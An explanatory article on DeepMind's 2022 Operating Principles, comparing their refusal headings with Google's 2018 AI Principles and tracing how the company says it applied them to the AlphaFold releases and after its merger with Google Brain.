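# DeepMind's Operating Principles: Widespread Benefit and Refused Applications

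## What the Operating Principles said

The Operating Principles are ten principles that DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, wrote for itself and described publicly in September 2022. Six are commitments, starting with social benefit. The other four cover technologies the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance tools.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010, hoping to build AI that could do almost anything. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a price that *DeepMind and Google*, a long account of the relationship, puts at $600 million. The laboratory then became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged it with Google's research group Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.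 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is listed first on the 2022 post about the Operating Principles, was to become the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

### Promises before 2022

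The oldest promise about the use of DeepMind's work dates from its sale to Google. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its military contracts, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the terms of the sale, no DeepMind technology would be used for "military or intelligence purposes". Perrigo (2025) gives a slightly different version in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, in which Hassabis obtained a pledge against use for "military or weapons purposes".

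The two versions differ because intelligence work and weapons are different things, and only the contract could settle which is right. The public has only Hassabis's account of it, which is probably sound in outline. When Perrigo put it to Hassabis in 2025 that the founders had signed a contract barring military use, Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the contract had existed. On either version, the promise covered military use in general, so it would have applied to a logistics system as well as a missile. It also bound Google, as the buyer, whatever DeepMind's own staff might think of a given project.

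According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating and expected the laboratory to run as a separate entity with Google's money and computers. After the purchase, Google set up an AI ethics board, but neither company would reveal its members.

On 3 October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study the effects of AI on the world and help engineers put ethics into practice. IBTimes UK reported that it began with eight staff and six outside fellows, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that DeepMind started from the premise that every application of AI "should remain under meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial ends. A weapon that picks its own targets seems hard to reconcile with that premise, though Legassick and Harding did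 not draw this conclusion.

The unit had its own principles, which DeepMind developed with the fellows, other academics and civil society groups. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) lists five: the work should bring social benefit, be rigorous and evidence-based, be transparent and open, draw on diverse disciplines, and be collaborative and inclusive. The survey presents them as rules for all of DeepMind's AI work. However, four of the five describe how to do good research, which fits a research unit better than a whole company, and none rules anything out.

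DeepMind ruled out work on lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, when it signed a public pledge against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) describes these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using them. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the pledge was announced (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). DeepMind signed as an organisation, and TNW (2018) lists all three of its founders among the individual signatories. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed, according to Turner.

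This promise is much narrower than the one from 2014. Conn explains that the definition excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could help an air force fly its drones without violating the pledge's wording, as long as a person made the decision to kill. However, the word "support" broadens the pledge, since it could cover a supplier that never works on weapons directly.

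On *Safety and Ethics*, an undated page of its old website, DeepMind cited the pledge as an example of "ruling out the use of AI technology in certain fields". It named no other field there.

### The ten headings

The Operating Principles became public on 14 September 2022 in a company post mainly about how DeepMind had decided to release AlphaFold. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (2022), Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues mention the principles in a single paragraph, but the list appears only in the illustrations. Each illustration has a text description for screen readers, and several of these descriptions reproduce words printed under the artwork. Together they give ten numbered headings.

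The six commitments are social benefit; scientific excellence and integrity; safety and ethics; accountability to people; sharing knowledge responsibly; and diversity, equity and inclusion. The descriptions give only a heading for each, so nobody outside the company can tell what, if anything, "accountability to people" required of a research team.

The refusals are longer, but the descriptions cut them short. The ellipses below are in the original.

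7. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm..." The important word is "overall". It calls for a net judgement, so a technology with known victims could pass if DeepMind expected the gains to be larger.
8. "Weapons..." A ban on every weapon could begin this way. So could a ban with a condition attached, for instance about the weapon's purpose or how far it acts on its own.
9. "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance..." Here too the missing words could matter a good deal, because a refusal of all surveillance and a refusal of unlawful surveillance would exclude very different sets of products.
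10. "Technologies whose purpose contravenes... international law and human rights." The gap is in the middle this time. The test applies to what a technology is for, and a general tool that somebody later misuses would seem to pass it.

Searches turn up no full text of the principles, archived or live, and no public mention of them before the September 2022 post. Google's AI Principles of June 2018 contain a similar list in complete sentences, but they can't reliably fill the gaps in DeepMind's list, because DeepMind may not have adopted Google's qualifications along with its headings. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote only that the two documents were "consistent", which would still be true if DeepMind's rules were stricter.

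One other description appears in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), for which Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered questions by email in June 2023. The article reports that the Operating Principles set out the laboratory's commitment to reducing risk and specify what it refuses to pursue, "such as autonomous weapons". If that phrase follows the text closely, the eighth heading might be narrower than the word "Weapons" suggests. This is weak evidence, because the phrase is the journalist's, who may have chosen autonomous weapons as a familiar example, given the 2018 pledge. The article is also not an independent check on the 2022 post, which Ibrahim wrote with four others.

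Ibrahim also told TNW that the principles "codify our aim to prioritize widespread benefit". The 2022 post uses nearly the same phrase, but widespread benefit is not one of the ten headings. The closest is the first, social benefit, which need not be widespread. A drug that cures a rare disease is a social benefit, though only a few thousand people may ever need it. "Prioritize" also implies that something else ranks lower, which could be revenue, speed or scientific prestige. DeepMind has not published a definition that says how many people must benefit or what ranks lower. It is therefore unclear what would breach this aim, whereas readers can at least argue about whether a contract or product fits the word "weapons".

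### What kind of document this is

The Operating Principles are company rules about which projects DeepMind's staff take on and what they publish or release. In 2022, an internal committee reviewed projects with the principles in mind.

Other documents set out how an AI system itself should behave. DeepMind published an example in the same month, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Its researchers broke the goal of a helpful, correct and harmless chatbot into detailed rules and trained the chatbot, Sparrow, to follow them. After training, Sparrow broke the rules only 8% of the time when people tried to make it do so. Nobody trains a model on the Operating Principles. A breach of them would be a decision by managers, and no comparable failure rate exists for such decisions.

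They also differ from the 2014 promise, which by Hassabis's account was a term in a contract. A company can rewrite principles it sets for itself, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues said that DeepMind continued to refine these. Hassabis told his biographer, in words that Turner quotes, that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, meaning that it would hold whether or not the people involved stayed well disposed. Later he put his effort into "creating real trust". The Operating Principles fit the later approach because they depend on the willingness of DeepMind and its owner to keep to them.

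### "Since DeepMind was founded"

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that the principles had been "at the heart of our decision making since DeepMind was founded". If they meant the ten headings, the list would date from 2010. But in the preceding sentence they wrote that the principles "have come to define" what DeepMind commits to and refuses, which suggests a slower development.

The earlier promises give the claim some support. By 2014, a founder cared enough about military use to make a ban on it a condition of selling the company. Social benefit comes first among both the five principles of 2017 and the ten of 2022. The 2018 pledge shows that the company was willing to publicly refuse a whole class of work. This is evidence of a lasting concern, but it doesn't cover the company's first three years.

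Surveys of AI ethics codes from the period cite DeepMind's 2017 Ethics & Society principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), which collected 27 sets from companies, governments and other bodies, has an entry for them, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the web page that carried them, as accessed in July 2019. As late as May 2022, Ibrahim's essay on responsibility at DeepMind, *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* (2022), did not name the Operating Principles. She wrote that formalising the company's ethics review group was one of her first initiatives after she joined in 2018. Silence proves little about how long an internal document has existed, since staff may use one for years before anyone publicises it. Still, Ibrahim's essay suggests that the review process was formalised about eight years after DeepMind was founded.

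The larger difficulty is that all four refusals follow the list Google published on 7 June 2018, in the same order and, as far as the ellipses let us check, in the same words. Two groups would not independently write phrases such as "cause or are likely to cause overall harm".

DeepMind appears to have borrowed the wording from Google, but this is not certain. The 2022 post mentions that DeepMind had contributed to standards "developed by Google", so DeepMind's staff may have helped write the 2018 text and may even have come up with some of its phrases. That would support part of the historical claim, but it would not show that the wording dates back to 2010, and nothing in the public record shows DeepMind using these four refusals before Google published them.

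By Hassabis's account, the 2014 condition barred all military use of DeepMind's technology, but none of the four refusal headings mentions the military. Translation software for an army, or a system that schedules its repairs, is neither a weapon nor surveillance, and it would breach the tenth heading only if its purpose were unlawful. Unless the missing words added restrictions, DeepMind's published refusals in 2022 allowed military work that its founders had tried to rule out eight years earlier.

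## How they compare with Google's 2018 AI Principles

Google's list of refused applications came out of a staff protest against military work. In September 2017 Google's cloud division took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. Google said its part was to identify objects in the video and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, and Fortune (2018) reported that over 3,000 employees had signed a petition against it by April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) reproduces their letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it "could easily be used to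 assist in these tasks". They asked Pichai to cancel the project and enforce a public policy against ever building "warfare technology".

About a dozen employees resigned. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), an executive reportedly told staff on 1 June that Google would not seek to extend its work on Maven. Pichai published the AI Principles six days later. The principles met only some of the protesters' demands. In the same post, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

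### The two lists side by side

Google's document has seven objectives for AI and four refusals. The table sets them against DeepMind's ten headings.

| Subject | Google's AI Principles (2018) | DeepMind's Operating Principles (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Social benefit | 1. Be socially beneficial | 1. Social benefit |
| Unfair bias | 2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | No separate heading |
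| Safety | 3. Be built and tested for safety | 3. Safety and ethics |
| Accountability | 4. Be accountable to people | 4. Accountability to people |
| Privacy | 5. Incorporate privacy design principles | No separate heading |
| Science | 6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence | 2. Scientific excellence and integrity |
| Permitted uses | 7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles | No separate heading |
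| Sharing knowledge | One sentence under objective 6 | 5. Sharing knowledge responsibly |
| Diversity | No separate objective | 6. Diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Overall harm | Refuses "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", with a balancing clause | 7. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm..." |
| Weapons | Refuses weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | 8. "Weapons..." |
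| Surveillance | Refuses technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | 9. "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance..." |
| Law and human rights | Refuses technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | 10. "Technologies whose purpose contravenes... international law and human rights" |
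| Reach of the refusals | Google will not "design or deploy" such AI | DeepMind refuses to pursue areas of "research and applications" |

The refusals match as far as DeepMind's are public, and a close reading of them has to use Google's full wording.

The commitments differ more. Bias, privacy and permitted uses matter most to a company that sells products to the public. DeepMind mainly did research, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that it had designed its principles for a "research-driven science company". This focus on research would also explain why sharing knowledge has its own heading. A laboratory loses control of its work when it publishes a paper or releases a model, much as a company does when it launches a product.

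A missing heading doesn't prove a missing rule, since "safety and ethics" could easily include privacy. The absence of a heading on permitted uses may matter more. Under that objective, Google listed four factors for judging a technology that people could use for good or ill:

- its primary purpose and likely use, including how easily somebody could adapt it to a harmful one
- whether it is unique or generally available
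- the scale of its impact
- whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom

DeepMind may have had a similar test, but none of its ten headings points to one.

### Refusing research

Suppose a researcher wants to publish a better method for tracking small moving objects in aerial video. Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four "application areas", but a general tracking method has no application yet. The promise would start to apply when somebody designed a system around the method. A laboratory that refuses whole areas of research could stop the paper, on the grounds that the method would help a drone find its target.

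If DeepMind meant this, its rule was stricter than Google's but also harder to apply. Most advances in AI could eventually contribute to weapons, and a laboratory that refused all of them would have little left to study. DeepMind's reviewers would have to ask what the research was aimed at, or how much more work it would take to produce a usable weapon from it. DeepMind did not publicly explain where it drew this line.

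The two companies may have differed less in practice than in wording, because Google also reviewed research. Six months after publishing its principles, Google reported that it had modified research on visual speech recognition, which infers speech from video of people's faces, to explain the technology's limitations and its benefits as an assistive tool.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a longer case, about models that make images from written descriptions. Google first blocked the models from depicting people, even in internal tests. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed less realistic pictures of people. It still decided not to release one of the models, Imagen, partly because of social biases such as a tendency to produce people with lighter skin. In both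 cases, the research went ahead and the reviews affected only how Google presented or released it, whereas refusing an area of research would mean never starting it.

### How each refusal works

Google's refusal to cause overall harm is conditional. Where there is a "material risk of harm", Google will proceed only if it believes that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and it will add suitable safety constraints. The word "substantially" makes this stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it also rules out projects whose benefits only slightly exceed their risks.

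The rule is still loose because Google did not define "material" or "substantially". Google's first objective already applies almost the same test to every project, so this refusal adds little beyond the word "only" and the safety constraints.

The refusal of weapons has no balancing clause. It depends instead on the principal-purpose test, which is whether a technology's main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The word "principal" exempts a technology that only occasionally hurts someone, and "directly" exempts distant contributions, such as payroll software for an air force. "Implementation" broadens the refusal, since it could cover a harmless invention that somebody has built into a weapon.

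Google's 2018 principles ruled out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...". The condition about injury might apply only to "other technologies", in which case Google ruled out all weapons, or it might apply to weapons as well. On the second reading, Google could work on an interceptor that only shoots down incoming missiles, because its purpose is not to injure anyone.

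Project Maven is a difficult case under this test. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage isn't a weapon, and whether it directly facilitates injury depends on what the people watching do next. Portside's *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked about this when the principles came out, said Google probably wouldn't take Maven on again because the project did not follow the "spirit" of the guidelines. That wording suggests Google wasn't sure the guidelines, as written, excluded it.

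The other two refusals depend on outside standards. Google refused surveillance only where it violates "internationally accepted norms", and other technologies only where their purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of law and human rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, criticised both phrases on the day the principles appeared. EFF (2018) argued that international agreements had not settled the way many of these legal principles apply to AI. On surveillance, it asked Google to commit to the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human-rights standards for government monitoring, instead of the "prevailing practice" of countries that spy on each other's citizens.

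This is a serious weakness. If common practice sets the norm, the refusal would exclude fewer surveillance techniques as more governments adopt them, and it would exclude the fewest where surveillance is most widespread.

### Three cases

Google's principles clearly rule out guidance software for a missile that an army fires at people, because the missile is a weapon and software that steers it directly facilitates injury. The weapons refusal has no exception for benefits, so a company couldn't justify the software by arguing that better guidance would spare bystanders or deter an attack. DeepMind's heading, "Weapons...", would presumably rule it out too, unless the missing words contain a large exception.

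A free database of protein structures is neither a weapon nor a surveillance tool, and its purpose is lawful, so only the refusal of overall harm could exclude it. Somebody might use the structures to help design a toxin. Under the balancing clause, reviewers would have to judge from the biology whether that risk is material and, if it is, whether the gains to medicine and biology substantially outweigh it. Free access affects both the gains and the risk, because it brings in more scientists but gives up control over who uses the data. DeepMind faced this choice with AlphaFold and decided to release the structures.

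It is much less clear how the weapons refusal applies to a general-purpose language model that a company sells to a defence ministry. Most of the ministry's staff would use it to write emails and summarise documents, and Google had listed "productivity tools" among the services it would continue to offer governments. But a targeting team could use the same model to help choose what to bomb. That use would breach the refusal if "implementation" includes what the customer does, but not if it includes only what Google builds. Google's cloud division admitted that it could not control all "downstream uses" of its technology.

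The four factors under Google's seventh objective help a little, since a standard chatbot fares better on them than a custom targeting assistant. But Google did not say how to weigh them, or what a seller should do if a customer's use changes after the sale.

Google staff described the rule in different ways. Jen Gennai, who led the team that applied the AI Principles, told MPs that Google did not develop or deploy technology that "can be used in weapons or a weapons system" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). A capable language model can be used in weapons, so her version would rule out the sale. She was summarising aloud, so the written text is better evidence of the rule, but she knew the rules as well as anyone at the company.

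Google's decisions about cloud computing, another general-purpose technology, were also mixed. In October 2018 it declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google as saying it "couldn't be assured" the work would fit the AI Principles, and that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract. In November 2021, with its refusal list unchanged, Google prepared to bid for JEDI's replacement. GovCon Wire reported that Thomas Kurian, by then head of Google Cloud, wrote that the Pentagon might use the new contract for personnel and medical records, and promised to follow the company's processes for the AI Principles.

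More than 1,000 employees wanted to know how the new contract differed from JEDI, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*. One good answer may be that the new contract had several vendors, which might make it easier for each to turn down particular jobs. But nobody could have worked out from the principles alone that Google should refuse one contract and seek the other.

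Google later made a sale very like the third case. Google Cloud (2025) announced in December 2025 that the US defence department had chosen Gemini for Government, a version of Google's AI for public bodies, for its entire workforce. The 2018 wording no longer applied, because Google had dropped its refusal list in February 2025, as Human Rights Watch (2025) reported.

### Who interprets the rules

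The wording is so open that much depends on who applies it. The balancing clause depends on what "we believe", and "we" means Google. EFF considered the principles a good first step and recommended that other companies adopt similar ones, but it objected that the public would have to rely on "internal, secret processes". Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, recommended an independent ethics board for any technology company that took on AI defence contracts. A Google employee similarly argued, in an article carried by Portside, that business concerns could skew the decisions without outside oversight. Google was still bidding for JEDI at the time.

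Google responded mostly by improving its internal review process. By December 2018, it had set up three levels of review: a responsible innovation team for first assessments, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. It had also completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, but Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service while it worked through "important technology and policy questions".

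Google's undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares Google's review method to case law. Reviewers consult outside advisers if they think it necessary. They apply precedents, and each decision can become a new one. Following precedent should make decisions more consistent, but in a court, outsiders can read the precedents and argue that a judge has misapplied them. Google published only some of its cases, which it selected itself.

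The process had some effect. Google gave up a product launch and, at least partly because of its principles, a chance at a Pentagon contract worth billions. But this doesn't address Eckersley's complaint. He wanted people outside the company to have a role, and the members of an internal committee, however careful, work for the same company as the sales team.

Google tried to bring in outside advisers. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns, who were to meet four times that year, starting in April. The council was meant to offer "diverse perspectives" and had no stated power to block a project. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted", and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. Final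 decisions stayed with Google's own reviewers and executives. In a later copy of its *AI Principles*, Google added a sentence under the four refusals warning that the list "may evolve".

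## How DeepMind says it applied them to AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use the structure to work out what the protein does and how a drug might act on it. Finding a structure by experiment can take years.

DeepMind chose the 2021 release of AlphaFold as its public example of the Operating Principles in use. Its account covers the outside advice it took and the committee that reviewed the release.

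### The Institutional Review Committee

The Institutional Review Committee (IRC) was the internal group that evaluated DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) dates it to 2019. McKee, who worked at Google DeepMind, took the date from the company's human rights policy.

That fits the ethics review group that Ibrahim formalised after joining in 2018. She let it meet several times before giving it a name or a specific objective, because she wanted people to talk candidly first. The group was probably the beginning of the IRC, though she didn't call it that.

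At about the same time, DeepMind set up another ethics committee that is easily confused with the IRC. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022) describes this Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which protects people who take part in the company's experiments. The IRC had a wider job and could review projects with no human participants, such as AlphaFold.

Paterson and Hawkins also wrote that under "safety and ethics", one of the ten headings, DeepMind committed to uphold and contribute to best practices, "including fairness and privacy", to avoid unintended outcomes that create risks of harm. The principles therefore covered fairness and privacy, though neither had its own heading.

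The IRC met every two weeks. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the members regularly found ways to expand a technology's benefits, suggested research or applications "to change or slow", and identified projects that needed more outside advice.

All of these powers are advisory. Enforcing a list of refused applications requires someone with the authority to reject a project, and DeepMind has not publicly said whether the IRC has that authority or whether a research team could overrule it. The committee "endorsed" the AlphaFold releases, which suggests that its approval mattered, but nobody outside DeepMind knows what would have happened if it had withheld approval.

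### The release, step by step

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest, held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only recently discovered. While preparing for the 2020 round, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might do very well, and began to ask what the system could do for biology, what unintended consequences it might have and how to share it responsibly.

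DeepMind's staff lacked expertise in many of these areas, so they consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues grouped the advice under three themes.

The most important consideration was the risk of harm. DeepMind was initially cautious about accidents and deliberate misuse, including how AlphaFold might combine with other technologies. After the discussions, it concluded that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not list these barriers, but *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) mentions that somebody still has to make or isolate the molecule in a laboratory, which takes specialised knowledge. This barrier also applies to a later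 version of AlphaFold.

This conclusion made the rest of the decision much easier, because Google's balancing clause applies only to a material risk of harm and so hardly matters when the added risk is slight. Many of the experts also argued strongly that AlphaFold would do the most good through "free and widespread access". This is the closest DeepMind has come to explaining what widespread benefit means in practice. For a tool useful across all of biology, it meant giving the tool away.

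AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. DeepMind had considered leaving out the low-confidence parts, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. Those parts turned out to be useful because, as TNW reported, low confidence is a good indicator that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

The experts also worried about fairness among scientists, because a free tool might mainly help well-funded laboratories. Neglected tropical diseases mostly affect poorer parts of the world and often attract little research money, so the experts urged DeepMind to offer hands-on support to researchers in these fields.

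The IRC then endorsed a set of releases. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not match them to particular commitments, but the likely matches are fairly clear:

- **Papers and code.** DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and soon added an online notebook where anyone could enter a sequence and get a structure. This served scientific excellence and integrity, since other researchers could check the method, and also sharing knowledge responsibly.
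- **A free database.** DeepMind built it with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. It began with every protein in the human body and grew to over 200 million structures, which served social benefit on a very large scale. Before AlphaFold, Kahn notes, scientists knew the structures of only about 100,000 proteins.
- **Confidence labels.** The database marks which areas of each prediction are reliable. This helps to prevent mistakes, so it fits safety and ethics as well as scientific integrity. DeepMind also designed the database with colour-blind users in mind, a small example of inclusion.
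- **Partnerships.** DeepMind worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, and with a British centre developing enzymes that break down plastic. The work on neglected diseases fits the commitment to equity.

Accountability to people is the hardest commitment to find in this list. The outside consultation comes closest, but the experts DeepMind consulted could only advise the company and had no stated way to hold it accountable.

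### One success, told afterwards

Anyone can check the results of this process, which include papers, code and a database. By February 2026, over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database, according to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company. The deliberations are harder to check. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who worked for DeepMind and chose AlphaFold as their example, described them in September 2022, when they already knew that AlphaFold was a major success and were not aware of any misuse.

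The account still has some value as evidence. The story about low-confidence predictions is the strongest part, because DeepMind admits that outsiders gave it a better idea than its own first one. A consultation held only for show would probably not have changed the product. Giving away the code also risked helping competitors of Isomorphic Labs, which launched the same year to turn DeepMind's research into drugs.

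However, we can learn very little about refusals from this case. The experts saw little danger and wanted a wide release, so the principles never required DeepMind to give up something it badly wanted to do. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not name any project that the IRC had turned down, give a rate of refusals, publish minutes, or report whether any of the 30 experts or any committee member had disagreed with the release.

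Searches for the committee by name turn up no project that it stopped or delayed. There may have been some, since companies rarely announce work they have abandoned, and a researcher who expected a refusal might never have proposed the project. But companies can publish such cases, as Google did when it held back its facial recognition service. Without a published example from DeepMind, outsiders can't tell whether the committee occasionally rejected projects or only improved ones that were already certain to go ahead.

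### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, a later release, was a much harder test of the commitment to widespread benefit. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and many drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published a paper on it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Kahn reports that in the companies' own tests, it accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the previous best software.

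This time the companies did not release the code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of 10 predictions a day that later rose to 20. They also had to choose from a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody outside the companies could use it to test a newly designed drug. Isomorphic Labs, meanwhile, was using the model to design drugs for itself and its pharmaceutical partners.

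By then DeepMind had merged with Google Brain and the Responsibility and Safety Council had taken over review, so the Operating Principles may not have governed the decision. But the company still described its aims the same way. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) promised to "share the widespread benefits to biology and humanity".

Many scientists were angry. In an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that outsiders could neither verify the paper's claims nor use the model on a large scale. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that computers can't run. Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into working software would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May, according to Genetic Engineering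 & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code but never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version before it came out.

Much of this criticism targeted the journal. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies "have the right to capitalize on their innovations" and thought the level of disclosure would have suited a company website. They objected to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper without meeting the usual standards.

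Other critics worried more about lost research. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that scientists had learned a great deal by studying where AlphaFold 2, the version released in 2021, succeeded and failed. His group had built a version that they could retrain. After training only on one common protein shape, the alpha helix, it could predict the rough geometry of another, the beta sheet. Nobody could do this kind of work through a website that returned 20 predictions a day.

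### Safety or business?

The public heard two reasons for withholding the code. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said the journal considers many factors when deciding whether to require code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (her full statement is in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024).

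The commercial reason fits the evidence better. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. John Jumper, who led the protein team, told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risk of helping someone make a bioweapon. Google's announcement suggests that this total includes the experts it consulted about AlphaFold 2.

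Jumper's statement does not rule out a safety motive. The companies may have judged the risk small partly because users would have access only to the website. If so, releasing the model itself would have needed a separate assessment, and they have not published one.

Kohli and a colleague at Isomorphic soon said they were working to release the model for academic use within six months. They roughly met that target. On 11 November 2024, Google released the code and made the weights available, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

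The terms for AlphaFold 3's weights were much tighter than those for AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits access to non-commercial organisations such as universities, and Google grants it at its "sole discretion". Recipients may not do research on behalf of companies or use the model's predictions to train a similar system. Each copy of the weights has a unique identifier, and Google may keep records to investigate violations.

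The identifiers and records could help trace someone who misused the model to make a toxin. But access depends mainly on whether the applicant is commercial. A university biologist can apply for the weights and a drug company can't, although the drug company isn't obviously more likely to build a weapon.

Google has since relaxed the terms for the code. The original licence barred commercial use, but by June 2026 the project's official page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows it. The weights remained restricted, so a company that wanted to use the code commercially would have to train its own model.

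Whether this broke the commitment to "prioritise" widespread benefit depends on what DeepMind meant by the word. The free website helped biologists who couldn't run the software themselves, and profits from new drugs could pay for treatments that reach many more people than the code would. But Kohli described balancing access with business, which isn't clearly putting either one first. Experts had advised DeepMind that free and widespread access to the earlier AlphaFold would bring the greatest benefit. DeepMind followed that advice when the release seemed safe and its drug business was new, but only partly once that business had more to lose.

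In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design engine that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in one benchmark. Scientific American reported that the system is proprietary and that the 27-page technical report gives little idea of how to achieve similar results. Isomorphic is a separate company, and DeepMind never publicly said that the Operating Principles applied to it. In November 2026 Isomorphic raised $5 billion, partly from Alphabet, to expand IsoDDE and develop the drugs it designs (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

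## What happened after the merger with Google Brain

When Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, the laboratory had both its own rules and Google's. Ibrahim still cited the Operating Principles in her interview with TNW that June. Searches turn up no later mention of the principles by the company.

### How Google's principles took over

By October 2023, Google DeepMind was saying that Google's AI Principles guide which projects it "will and will not pursue". The company wrote this in Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), after the British government asked how it handled the risks of advanced AI. A year earlier, DeepMind had assigned that role to its own Operating Principles. The response lists Google's seven objectives and four refusals in full but omits the ten headings of the Operating Principles.

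The internal review group also had a new name, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Google DeepMind wrote that the RSC had met regularly "for more than five years", which would date it to 2018, the year Ibrahim joined and began formalising the company's ethics review. The RSC is therefore probably the IRC renamed, although the company doesn't seem to have announced this.

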